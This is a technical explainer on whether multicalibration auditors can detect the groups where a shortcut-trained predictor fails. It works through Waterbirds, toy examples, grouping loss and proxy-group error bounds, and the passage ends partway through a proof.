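# Can multicalibration auditors identify the groups on which a learned shortcut fails?

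## What does multicalibration promise, and what is a shortcut-failure group?

A predictor is a program that takes a description of a case and returns the probability of some outcome. It is multicalibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, both over the whole population and within each of many overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration as a protection against discrimination in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A lender's model, for instance, could predict the right average repayment rate for a poor community and still underrate the people in it who would repay. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a version of multicalibration that Meta runs on hundreds of machine-learning models.

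Shortcut learning is a common fault in trained models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites earlier work in which networks learned to recognise pneumonia partly from the metal tokens that particular hospitals leave in their chest X-rays. Such a model errs on cases where the shortcut suggests the wrong answer, and it can be very confident in those errors. Multicalibration would correct them if those cases formed one of the groups it covers. Whether they can form one depends on how the groups are defined.

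### Calibration on average and calibration by group

A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability v, a fraction v turn out positive. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, uses the example of a risk score with which a hospital chooses patients for a follow-up visit. About 30% of the patients who score 0.3 should go on to have the bad outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients score 0.3 and 300 of them have it, so the score is calibrated at that value. Half of these patients attend clinic A, where 50 of 500 have the outcome, and half attend clinic B, where 250 of 500 do. The true rates are 10% and 50%, so the score is 20 percentage points too high at clinic A and 20 too low at clinic B, and the two errors cancel in the total.

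To rule this out one has to check the predictions group by group. Write x for the input, y for the outcome (0 or 1) and f(x) for the predicted probability. An auditor is a function that picks out a group, with value 1 inside it and 0 outside, or that weights cases by degree. The auditor class is the set of auditors for which someone claims a guarantee. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, study a fairly weak guarantee of this kind. A predictor is multiaccurate over a class C, with tolerance α, if every auditor c in C satisfies

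$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,c(x)\,(y-f(x))\,\big]\right|\le\alpha .$$

The symbol E stands for the average over the whole population, and the quantity between the bars is the violation.

Multiaccuracy still lets errors cancel inside a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a group in which everyone has a true probability of 1/2, and a predictor that gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average error is zero and the predictions are useless. Multicalibration closes the gap by letting the auditor depend on the prediction as well as on the input. In the notation of Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, the auditor becomes h(x, f(x)), and for ordinary probability forecasts the condition is

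$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,h(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\,\big]\right|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the class.}$$

An auditor may now equal 1 for clinic B patients who score 0.3 and 0 for everybody else. Inputs with the same predicted probability form a level set, so the condition amounts to checking each group within each level set. Okoroafor's version is stricter for the same α because it adds up the violations over all level sets and compares the total with the tolerance.

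Both formulas weight groups by size, so a group's violation is its share of the population times its average error. If the 500 clinic B patients, whose average error is 0.2, belong to a hospital population of 10,000, their share is 5% and their violation is 0.01. The score therefore passes when α is 0.02. A group with share γ can have an average error of up to α/γ, and a group whose share is below α gets no protection.

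Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measured the error inside each group rather than averaging it over the whole population, as does *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026). They did so because, under population-wide averaging, a predictor could spread its output over many values, each for a handful of people, and make every violation tiny. Small groups are still at a disadvantage under the original definition. Its guarantee covers only groups above some minimum share γ of the population, and the upper bound on the number of labelled cases needed grows as 1/γ<sup>3/2</sup> as γ shrinks.

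### Why the promise stops at identifiable groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that no one could achieve calibration on every group from a small sample, because it would essentially require perfect predictions for each individual. Once the outcomes are known, someone may produce a set of people who did better than predicted, which could reflect a failure of the learning algorithm or just luck. They therefore require calibration only on sets that an efficient computation could have identified from the available data. They fix a class of computations in advance, such as conjunctions of four attributes or small decision trees, and require calibration on every sufficiently large group that some member of the class computes. A richer class gives a stronger guarantee.

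Their example is a forecast, made a year ahead, of rain on ten winter days in two cities. It gives each day a 0.8 chance of rain in city A and 0.2 in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of city A complains that the forecast was too gloomy about her sunny days, which were as sunny as anyone else's. But nothing distinguished those days from the wet ones beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on a subgroup "only identifiable a posteriori". In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, if that set can be defined after the fact.

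This matters for shortcuts because the cases on which a shortcut fails seem at first to be just a set of misclassified cases.

### The loop of audit and correction

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a procedure for producing a multicalibrated predictor. It starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone and divides the probability scale into narrow bins, which serve as level sets. Then it repeats the following.

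1. Take a group from the class and a bin, and find the members of the group whose current prediction lies in that bin. Skip the bin if it holds too small a fraction of the group.
2. Compare their average prediction with an estimate, from labelled data, of how often the outcome occurs among them.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance allows, shift all of their predictions by the difference, cutting off anything below 0 or above 1.
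4. Stop when no group and bin needs a correction.

For the hospital score, the loop would raise predictions for clinic B patients from 0.3 to 0.5 and lower those for clinic A patients from 0.3 to 0.1. The loop eventually stops because each correction reduces the squared difference between predictions and true probabilities, summed over everyone. Shifting the predictions for n people by their exact average error δ lowers that sum by nδ², which for clinic B is 500 × 0.04 = 20. The sum starts no higher than the population size and cannot fall below zero, and each correction lowers it by at least a fixed amount, so the number of corrections is finite.

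Later versions start from an already trained model and replace the list of groups with a learning algorithm. Kim and colleagues fit ridge regression or a decision tree to the residual, the gap between prediction and outcome. If the fitted function correlates with the residual on labelled data, it identifies a group with a violation, and the procedure uses the function to correct the predictions. In Ye and Li's general form, the loop fits candidate auditors on one set of data, picks the one with the worst violation on another, and corrects the predictions. They also prove that the final predictor is calibrated on both the original class of auditors and the combinations that successive corrections build up, which can be a much richer set. Those combinations are still functions of the auditors' inputs and the predictions, so repeating the loop cannot add information that neither contains.

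### Waterbirds

The standard test bed for shortcuts is Waterbirds, an image collection that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assembled for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training images 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so the background predicts the label well and has nothing to do with what makes it correct. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, counted the groups from the dataset's own records:

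| Bird | Background | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 642 |

The smallest group is thus waterbirds on land, with 56 of 4,795 training images, as Sagawa and colleagues also state. Kirichenko and colleagues report the same four numbers but list the groups in a different order, which would make the 56 images landbirds on water. This seems to be a mistake.

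Here the bird is the causal feature, which determines the label; many papers call it the core feature. The background is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in most training data but does not determine it. The failure group consists of the images in which bird and background disagree. In the training set, these are the 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water, which make up 5% of the images. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test set, so the failure group makes up half of it.

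*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and carries none in deployment. The background in Waterbirds doesn't meet this definition, because the bird alone determines the label and the background adds no information once the bird is known. A network that relies on the background therefore does so for some reason other than missing information, and a predictor that always identified the bird correctly would make no errors.

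Networks rely on it. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network. Its average test accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%.

A predictor that uses only the background and outputs the correct training frequencies gives every image with a water background a 0.85 probability of showing a waterbird (1,057 of 1,241), and every image with a land background 0.016 (56 of 3,554). This predictor is perfectly calibrated over the training population, but it is wrong on all 56 waterbirds on land, with 98% confidence. The violation on those 56 is still only about 0.011 (56/4,795 × 0.984), because it is weighted by their share of the population. For the 184 landbirds on water, it is about 0.033. Auditing the whole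 failure group together gives 0.021, because the predictions are too low for the waterbirds and too high for the landbirds, so the errors partly cancel. Checking each level set separately prevents that cancellation, which is a good reason to want multicalibration here and not just multiaccuracy. However, the 56 waterbirds are such a small share of the population that a tolerance of 0.02 would still leave them unprotected.

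### Four situations an auditor can be in

The failure group in Waterbirds is more than a list of mistakes drawn up afterwards, because a person can see the mismatch between bird and background in a photograph without knowing the label. But an auditor has to compute the group from whatever it takes as input. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention that a prediction about an individual is a function of that individual's recorded features, given by a map φ, and then drop φ from the notation because they assume it is fixed and simple. With neural networks it is neither, so the notation has to include it again. The representation φ(x) is the vector that a network computes from an input x at some layer, and auditors built on the network work from that vector. If an audit finds no violation, the predictor may be sound on the failure group, or the auditors may have been unable to pick the group out,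 which can happen in several different ways.

The causal feature may be absent from the recorded input. If the Waterbirds photographs showed only the scenery and not the birds, no auditor, however powerful, could recover the group from them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own setting, where the attributes may be too few to identify the qualified members of a community. In the extreme case, the only recorded attribute is membership in the community itself. Multicalibration then has little to offer, and the remedy is better measurement.

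In other cases, the input contains the causal feature but the representation has lost it. Suppose a layer maps an image of a gull in a bamboo forest and an image of a landbird in the same forest to the same vector. Every function of φ(x) then gives them the same value, so no auditor on that layer can separate them, though one that worked from the pixels might. In practice the loss will often be partial. The choice of representation can matter. Kim and colleagues audited a face classifier more effectively with features from a separately trained network than with the classifier's own.

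In another situation, the representation carries the causal feature, as Kirichenko and colleagues report for networks trained on Waterbirds, but the auditors cannot use it because they search functions of the wrong form or have too little data. Kearns and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It treats the races alike overall and the sexes alike overall, so auditors that test one attribute at a time find nothing. A failure group has the same structure, because membership depends on whether bird type and background disagree, and a linear function of the two cannot compute that. Access to the prediction helps, because every image to which the background-only predictor gives 0.016 has a land background, so the failure group among those images is the waterbirds. Even then, fifty-six examples are few for learning what a waterbird looks like in a forest,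 and Kim and colleagues warn that an expressive auditor will eventually start fitting noise. Searching a large class of functions can also be computationally hard.

Finally, some auditor in the class may approximate the group closely enough, and there may be enough labelled data to find that auditor. If the violation then exceeds α, the audit detects it and the loop raises the predictions for the waterbirds on land from 0.016 towards 1.

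## Can auditors that see only the shortcut detect where it fails?

Auditors that see only the shortcut cannot detect where it fails, because a calibrated predictor passes every test they can run, however wrong it is on the failure group. A toy version of Waterbirds with two yes-or-no features shows why.

The causal feature C is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label Y equals C. The shortcut S agrees with C 95% of the time, whichever value C takes. For example, C = 1 could mean that the bird is a waterbird, and S could be the background. The representation keeps only S, so φ(x) = S. The calibrated prediction given S is f = 0.05 + 0.9S, which is 0.95 when S = 1 and 0.05 when S = 0.

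| C | S | Share of population | Prediction f | Outcome Y | Error Y − f | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.02375 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | −0.02375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1 | +0.95 | +0.02375 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.02375 |

The two middle rows make up the failure group, which is 5% of the population. Every case with S = 1 and C = 0 receives a prediction of 0.95 but is negative, and every case with S = 0 and C = 1 receives a prediction of 0.05 but is positive.

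An auditor that works from S must give one value, a, to all cases with S = 1 and one value, b, to all cases with S = 0. From the last column of the table, its violation is

$$a\,(0.02375-0.02375)+b\,(0.02375-0.02375)=0 .$$

Whether the auditor is a lookup table or a deep network makes no difference. Giving it the prediction as a second input doesn't help, because the prediction is a function of S. More data doesn't help either. Among 10,000 labelled cases, about 5,000 have S = 1, and about 250 of those are negative, give or take 15. A prediction of 0.95 implies the same number of negatives, so the auditor can't tell the 250 failures from the errors expected of a good forecast.

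### The violation is a covariance

The same thing happens with any representation. Suppose f(x) is the true average of Y among cases with the same φ(x), written E[Y | φ]. Take any group g, with value 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, whether or not φ determines who belongs to it. Among cases that share a representation, f is a constant equal to the average of Y, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g\,(Y-f)\mid\phi]=\mathbb{E}[gY\mid\phi]-\mathbb{E}[g\mid\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\phi]=\mathrm{Cov}(g,Y\mid\phi).$$

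Averaging over all representations gives the violation on the group:

$$\mathbb{E}[g\,(Y-f)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(g,Y\mid\phi)\big].$$

The covariance is positive if members of the group have higher outcomes than other cases with the same representation, and negative if they have lower ones. When g is a function of φ, cases with the same representation are either all members or all non-members, so there is no comparison to make and the covariance is zero. The argument also covers auditors that give cases graded weights.

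We can check this using the group with S = 1 and C = 0. Among cases with S = 1, its members are exactly those with Y = 0, so g = 1 − Y and the covariance is minus the variance of Y, or −0.95 × 0.05 = −0.0475. Among cases with S = 0, the group has no members, so the covariance is zero. Half the population has S = 1, so the average is −0.02375. Multiplying the group's share in the table, 0.025, by its error, −0.95, gives the same figure.

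A hidden group can also be harmless. If some of the photographs were taken on a Tuesday, and the day is unrelated to the bird given the background, the covariance is zero even though no function of φ identifies those photographs. The groups of concern are those whose membership helps predict the outcome even when φ is known.

*Omnipredictors* (2021) defines multicalibration using covariance. The definition divides the inputs into parts, much like level sets, and requires every auditor to have a covariance of at most α with the label inside each part. This means that an auditor's average value within a part must be nearly the same for the positive cases as for all cases. In the toy example, the parts are S = 1 and S = 0. Any function of S is constant within each part, so it has zero covariance with the label and passes, whereas C equals 1 for every positive case and 0 for every negative one.

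Statisticians who evaluate forecasts faced the same problem earlier. According to *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (2015), a forecast that fails a test cannot be optimal for any body of information that includes the variables in the test. So if an auditor on φ finds a violation, the predictor is also not optimal given the full input, but a clean audit on φ does not imply that the predictor is optimal given the full input.

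*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) discusses a bank's value at risk, a loss that its portfolio should exceed only rarely, say on 1% of days. The usual check counts how often losses exceed the forecast. A correctly specified forecast that ignores recent market history passes this check just as well as one that uses that history. Average scores do separate the two, because better information lowers the expected penalty unless it leaves the forecast unchanged. In the toy example, the mean squared error is 0.0475 for f and zero for a predictor that uses C. But this comparison requires already having the better-informed predictor.

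### Errors that cancel within the failure group

A multiaccuracy audit would still detect no error even if the auditors were given the failure group itself, as a function equal to 1 whenever C and S disagree. The cases with S = 1 contribute −0.02375 and those with S = 0 contribute +0.02375, so they cancel. The average prediction in the group is 0.5 and half of its members are positive, so the predictions are correct on average even though each one is off by 0.95.

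*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines multiaccuracy and multicalibration by how well an observer could distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the predictor's own probabilities. The observer knows the outcome and whether the case is in the group, and under multicalibration also knows the prediction.

In the toy example, an observer who knows only the outcome and whether C and S disagree cannot tell real outcomes from simulated ones. An observer who also knows the prediction can sometimes tell them apart, because real outcomes always go against the favoured prediction in the failure group and never do outside it. Simulated outcomes break this rule 9.5% of the time, either because a case outside the group goes the unlikely way (0.95 × 0.05) or because a case inside it goes the likely way (0.05 × 0.95). The distance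 between the real and simulated data is therefore 0.095, compared with zero under multiaccuracy.

Checking each level set separately has the same effect. Among cases with a prediction of 0.95, the failure group contains only the negatives with S = 1, so nothing offsets their violation of −0.02375. Okoroafor describes groups with auditors that equal +1 inside and −1 outside, which doubles the size of the violation in each level set and again gives a total of 0.095 over both. These conventions matter when comparing tolerances between papers. With 0-or-1 groups and one level set at a time, this predictor would pass at α = 0.03.

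### Adding the causal feature

Now let the representation contain both C and S, and leave the predictor as it was. This is the position of an auditor working on a layer that holds more than the network's output uses. The error becomes

$$Y-f=C-0.9\,S-0.05 ,$$

a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant. A linear auditor can equal it exactly, and the violation of that auditor is the mean squared error, 0.0475. Ordinary regression of the errors on C and S would find these weights from a modest amount of data. Adding the fitted function to f turns the prediction into C, which is right in every case.

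A linear auditor can succeed here even though no linear function can compute membership in the failure group, which is an exclusive-or of C and S. The auditor only needs a function that correlates with the signed error, which is linear because it is positive in one half of the failure group and negative in the other. A linear function cannot even approximate membership, because the failure group makes up 5% of the cases at each value of C and at each value of S, so the best linear estimate is 0.05 for everyone. A researcher who trained a linear model to pick out the failure group from this representation would fail, and might wrongly conclude that an audit was hopeless.

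Auditing only the waterbirds, the group C = 1, would also be enough. All of them are positive and their average prediction is 0.905, so their average error is 0.095. They make up half the population, so the violation is 0.0475. *Omnipredictors* shows more generally that if a predictor passes every auditor in a class at tolerance α, it passes weighted sums of them at αW, where W is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The linear auditor above has weights of 1 and 0.9, so a predictor that passes C and S separately at α also passes the linear auditor at 1.9α.

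Splitting by level set then removes the exclusive-or, as in Waterbirds, because each level set contains only one value of S. A predictor that passes for C within each level set therefore also passes for the failure group. This requires that the shortcut can be inferred from the prediction. If a network combined several cues, so that a single level set contained birds on both backgrounds, the exclusive-or would return and a linear auditor might miss part of the group.

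Level sets also make the repair faster. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the correction loop can only shift all the predictions for C = 1 together. The first shift is 0.095, which raises the prediction for waterbirds on land from 0.05 to 0.145. Later shifts get smaller as the average error shrinks. After 16 shifts in total, the violation is within tolerance and the loop stops, leaving the prediction for those birds at about 0.60. A loop that corrects each level set separately raises it from 0.05 to 1 in one correction.

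### Lost by the representation, or never in the input

An auditor on S gets the same clean result whether the network discarded C or the input never contained it. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, gives a formula that separates these cases. Write p for the true probability of a positive outcome given the whole input x, and q for the true probability given only φ(x). For a predictor f that uses only φ(x), the mean squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, splits into three terms:

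$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{refinement loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(q-f)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} .$$

Refinement loss is the uncertainty that remains even with the full input. Grouping loss comes from treating different inputs alike because they share a representation. Auditors on φ can detect only the calibration loss. The terms for the toy predictor are as follows.

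| Where C went | Refinement loss | Grouping loss | Calibration loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the input, lost by the representation | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Never in the input | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |

When the representation has lost C, auditors that take the pixels as input could still find the violation. The function p − q is one such auditor, and the violation it finds equals the grouping loss if the predictor has no calibration loss. Tasche cites earlier advice to train a new model to reduce the grouping loss.

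If the input x never contained C, then p itself is 0.95 for every case with S = 1, and even an auditor with unlimited data and computing power could not use x to find fault with f. The framework of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measures a group's error against the true probability given all the information available to the algorithm. Here f equals that probability, so it passes for every collection of groups, and its errors count as bad luck under this framework. The waterbirds on land are then in the same position as the sunny days in the rainy city, except that a person standing in the forest could have seen the bird.

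Grouping loss is common in practice. *Beyond calibration* (2022) reports that image and language networks can be well calibrated, if necessary after post-training adjustment, and still be overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others with the same score. For ConvNeXt, an image network, the grouping loss exceeded the calibration loss. However, these results concern information missing from the network's final score, and an inner layer may still hold some of it.

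In a medical example, people recovered information that a set of models had not used. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) tested eight leading chest X-ray models on 500 images for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight models called the same 148 patients positive, so their predictions did not distinguish between these patients. Three radiologists, who saw only the X-rays, correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this group who did not have the condition. They also wrongly cleared 16%, 27% and 7% of those who did. On balance, their readings carried information about the outcome, and that information must have come from the images.

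I would not read too much into the exact size of this effect.

The reference diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so shared habits of reading X-rays may explain part of the result. The comparison also used only the models' final outputs, and auditors with access to the models' inner layers might have separated some of the same patients.

Alur and colleagues ran another test with a much larger class of models. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms used 33 features extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people and their age distribution. A predictor multicalibrated over shallow decision trees on those features was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human judges. Even so, the human guesses still predicted success within every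 nonempty level set. The judges may have used something visible in the photographs that the 33 features omit, or a pattern in those features that deeper trees might have captured. Alur and colleagues note that, in general, an expert may have information that the input lacks, apply a rule outside the model class, or both.

### Groups that the features make only probable

Multicalibration was designed for computationally identifiable groups, where a person's features determine whether they belong. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) contrasts these with statistically identifiable groups, where the features give only a probability of membership, as a surname does for ethnicity.

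They propose two ways to measure calibration for such groups. One assigns each case to its most likely group, and the other counts it towards every group in proportion to the probability of membership. Their algorithm multicalibrates over all the plausible ways of dividing up the population, and it doesn't need the groups to be clearly separated. Its total error over T predictions grows roughly as T<sup>1/2</sup>, compared with T<sup>2/3</sup> for the obvious method of finding the clusters first, so calibrating predictions for a group can be easier than identifying its members.

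That result does not carry over to the toy example, where the probability of being in the failure group given S is 0.05 for everyone. Assigning each case to its most likely group leaves the failure group empty. Counting every case at a weight of 0.05 gives a violation of zero in both level sets, because the weight is the same whether f gets the case right or wrong.

The reason is that Dai and colleagues assume in their model that group membership carries no further information about the outcome once the features are known. This assumption makes every term in the covariance identity zero, so the best predictor from the features is right on average for each group. When the features contain only S, a failure group violates the assumption as strongly as possible, because among cases with S = 1, all of its members are negative and everyone else is positive. The outcome would reveal which of these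 cases belong to the group, but it is seen only after the prediction has been made.

Kurbucz (2026), in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, works out what an analyst needs in order to measure a hidden group's outcomes. The motivating case is American lending, where regulators often do not know a borrower's race and estimate its probability from surname and address. Let X be the features already taken into account, let G be membership in the hidden group, and let p now stand for a calibrated probability of membership. If belonging to the group shifts the expected outcome by a constant τ, and p tells nothing more about the outcome once G and X are known, then

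$$\tau=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p\,(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p\mid X)\big]} .$$

The denominator measures how much p varies among people with the same X. If p is a function of X, it does not vary among them, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Kurbucz shows that, under mild conditions, a range of values of τ then fits the same data.

The toy example shows how wide that range can be. Here the hidden group is the cases with C = 1, and X is S. In one world C determines the label, as before, and τ is 1. In a second world the label is positive with probability 95% when S = 1 and 5% when S = 0. C is drawn separately with the same probabilities and has no effect on the label, so τ is 0. Anyone who records only S and Y gets data with the same distribution in both worlds. No predictor could do better than this one in the second world, but in the first it is confidently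 wrong about cases where looking at the bird would reveal the label.

In principle, a weak extra signal is enough to distinguish these worlds. If a witness names the bird correctly 60% of the time, regardless of the background, the probability of a waterbird varies slightly among cases with the same S, and the formula gives the right τ. But the variance in the denominator is only about 0.0004, so the estimate would need a lot of data, and a small miscalibration in p could cause a large error in it.

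## How much protection remains if auditors can only approximate the group?

An auditor that picks out nearly the right cases gives some protection to the whole group, and a short derivation shows how much. Let g be the membership function of the failure group, and let h be an auditor that the class does contain. The violation on g splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[g\,(Y-f)]=\mathbb{E}[h\,(Y-f)]+\mathbb{E}[(g-h)(Y-f)] .$$

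The first part is the violation on h, which a passed audit keeps below α. The second part comes only from cases where g and h differ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[g\,(Y-f)]\big|\;\le\;\big|\mathbb{E}[h\,(Y-f)]\big|+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]} .$$

The violation on the group is therefore at most the violation on the auditor, plus the distance between the two functions times the predictor's root mean squared error. The extra term is small if the auditor is close to the group or the predictor is accurate.

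### A bound from the proxy's error rate

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, turn this into a bound that an analyst can compute without ever seeing group membership and outcomes together. The analyst has features and outcomes but no record of, say, race. A separate developer has features and race, and supplies a proxy ĝ, a yes-or-no function of the features that stands in for the true group. The developer also reports err(ĝ), the fraction of the population that the proxy puts on the wrong side. Writing MSE for the predictor's mean squared error, their Lemma 4.1 states that

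$$\text{violation on } g\;\le\;\text{violation on } \hat g+\min\!\big(\mathrm{err}(\hat g),\ \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}\cdot\mathrm{err}(\hat g)}\big).$$

The square root comes from applying Cauchy–Schwarz. The squared difference between two yes-or-no functions is 1 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the error rate. The plain error rate comes from a cruder argument. Each prediction is off by at most 1, so the disagreements can add at most their share of the population.

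The plain error rate is the smaller of the two when err is below the MSE, that is, when the proxy predicts membership better than the model predicts outcomes. When the model is more accurate, the square root is smaller. For example, with an MSE of 0.01 and a proxy error of 0.04, the extra term is 0.02. The same term applies to multicalibration if the violations are summed over level sets.

In the toy example where the representation keeps only the shortcut S, the group with S = 1 and C = 0 makes up 2.5% of the population. The best yes-or-no proxy computable from S includes nobody. It is wrong only about the group's members, so its error rate is 0.025, whereas a proxy that included everyone with S = 1 would be wrong about 47.5% of the population. The MSE is 0.0475, so the bound uses the plain error rate. The empty proxy group has no violation, so the bound is 0.025.

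The true violation is 0.02375, close to the bound of 0.025. But the bound offers no protection, because a violation of 0.025 on a group of this size means an average error of 1.

For the whole failure group, which is 5% of the population, the square-root (Cauchy–Schwarz) term sets the bound. "Nobody" now has an error rate of 0.05, slightly above the MSE, so the bound is √(0.0475 × 0.05), or about 0.0487. The true violation, summed over both level sets, is 0.0475. Graded weights don't help much either. The function of S closest to the smaller group gives every case with S = 1 a weight of 0.05, which lowers that group's Cauchy–Schwarz term only from 0.0345 to 0.0336.

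For any group, an empty proxy, which labels nobody a member, has an error rate equal to the group's share of the population. In the toy example, this proxy is 97.5% accurate but identifies no members of the group. A proxy's error rate therefore means little until one compares it with the group's share.

Bharti and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, by constructing cases that reach it. In one, the proxy includes no outsiders but misses some members, and the model predicts 1 for every missed member while the label is 0. A shortcut failure has the same form. The toy predictor falls short of the worst case only because it outputs 0.95 instead of 1. They note that an analyst could tighten the bound by using the full observed distribution of predictions, outcomes and proxy membership. In the toy example, that would lower it from 0.025 to 0.02375, the true violation, because no group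 of that size could have a larger violation than one made up entirely of the largest errors.

A better proxy helps, though less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the representation keeps some further signal, and a proxy built on it finds 80% of the group while wrongly including 1% of the other cases with S = 1. This proxy classifies 99% of the population correctly. Among cases with S = 1, calibrating the predictions separately inside and outside the proxy group changes them from 0.95 to 0.19 inside and 0.99 outside. Most of the failure group now has predictions on the correct side of 1/2, but predictions for the missed fifth, who are all negative cases, get worse, rising from 0.95 to 0.99. The average error over the whole group is 0.35, compared with the bound of 0.39.

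### What a tolerance allows in a small group

Even an auditor that matches the group exactly gives a weak guarantee if the group is small, because a tolerance of α allows an average error of α divided by the group's share of the data. For the 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images, α = 0.01 allows an average error of 0.86. A predictor could pass the audit while giving these birds an average probability of 0.14 of being waterbirds.

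Sagawa and colleagues used two other datasets whose smallest groups make up an even smaller share of the data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the person's sex is the shortcut. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. An audit of MultiNLI would examine the three labels one at a time.

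| Dataset | Smallest group | Training cases | Share | Average error allowed at α = 0.01 | α needed to hold it to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 | 1.17% | 0.86 | 0.0012 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 | 0.85% | No limit | 0.00085 |
| MultiNLI | Sentence follows, with a negation word | 1,521 of 206,175 | 0.74% | No limit | 0.00074 |

CelebA has about 25 times as many cases in its smallest group as Waterbirds, but the guarantee for them is weaker because it depends on the group's share of the data, not its number of cases. A stricter tolerance would fix this but require more labelled data. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, the number of labelled cases that suffices to check a whole class of auditors grows as 1/α², where α is the tolerance, so tightening α from 0.01 to 0.0012 multiplies that number by about 70.

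Another remedy is to measure the error inside each group, as the original definition of multicalibration does, so that small groups get the same nominal tolerance as large ones. For groups that the learners added in each round of boosting can compute, *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* bounds this normalised error by how much the predictions change from one round to the next. Normalising does not help with a group that the auditors can only approximate, because the proxy's error must also be divided by the group's share of the data. A proxy that misplaced 28 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images would be 99.4% accurate but could still allow an average error of 0.5 among the 56 birds in the group.

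Auditors can also strengthen the guarantee by changing the data. Kim and colleagues point out that their guarantee improves as the group's share grows, and that the audit data may deliberately over-represent some people. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of the Waterbirds test set (642 of 5,794), so α = 0.01 would allow an average error of only 0.09 on that group. But Sagawa and colleagues could balance that set because they had pasted the birds onto the backgrounds. An auditor who doesn't know what the shortcut is cannot balance the data against it.

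### From average error to wrong answers

A small average error can hide many wrong answers if mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which multiaccuracy limits the wrong answers themselves. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the input determines the label y, and considers a group with a share of at least γ. Define a signed function that equals +1 on negative members of the group, −1 on positive members and 0 on everyone else. If some auditor in the class differs from this function by at most τ on average, and the predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α, then

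$$\text{fraction of the group misclassified}\;\le\;\frac{2(\alpha+\tau)}{\gamma}.$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. Multiplying the signed function by f − y gives the absolute error |f − y| for every member, so nothing cancels. The average of this product over the population is the group's total absolute error, as a share of the population.
2. Multiaccuracy limits the same average to α when the auditor replaces the signed function. The replacement changes the average by at most τ, so the total absolute error is at most α + τ.
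3. Each misclassified case is off by at least 1/2, so misclassified members make up at most 2(α + τ) of the population. Dividing by γ gives their fraction of the group.

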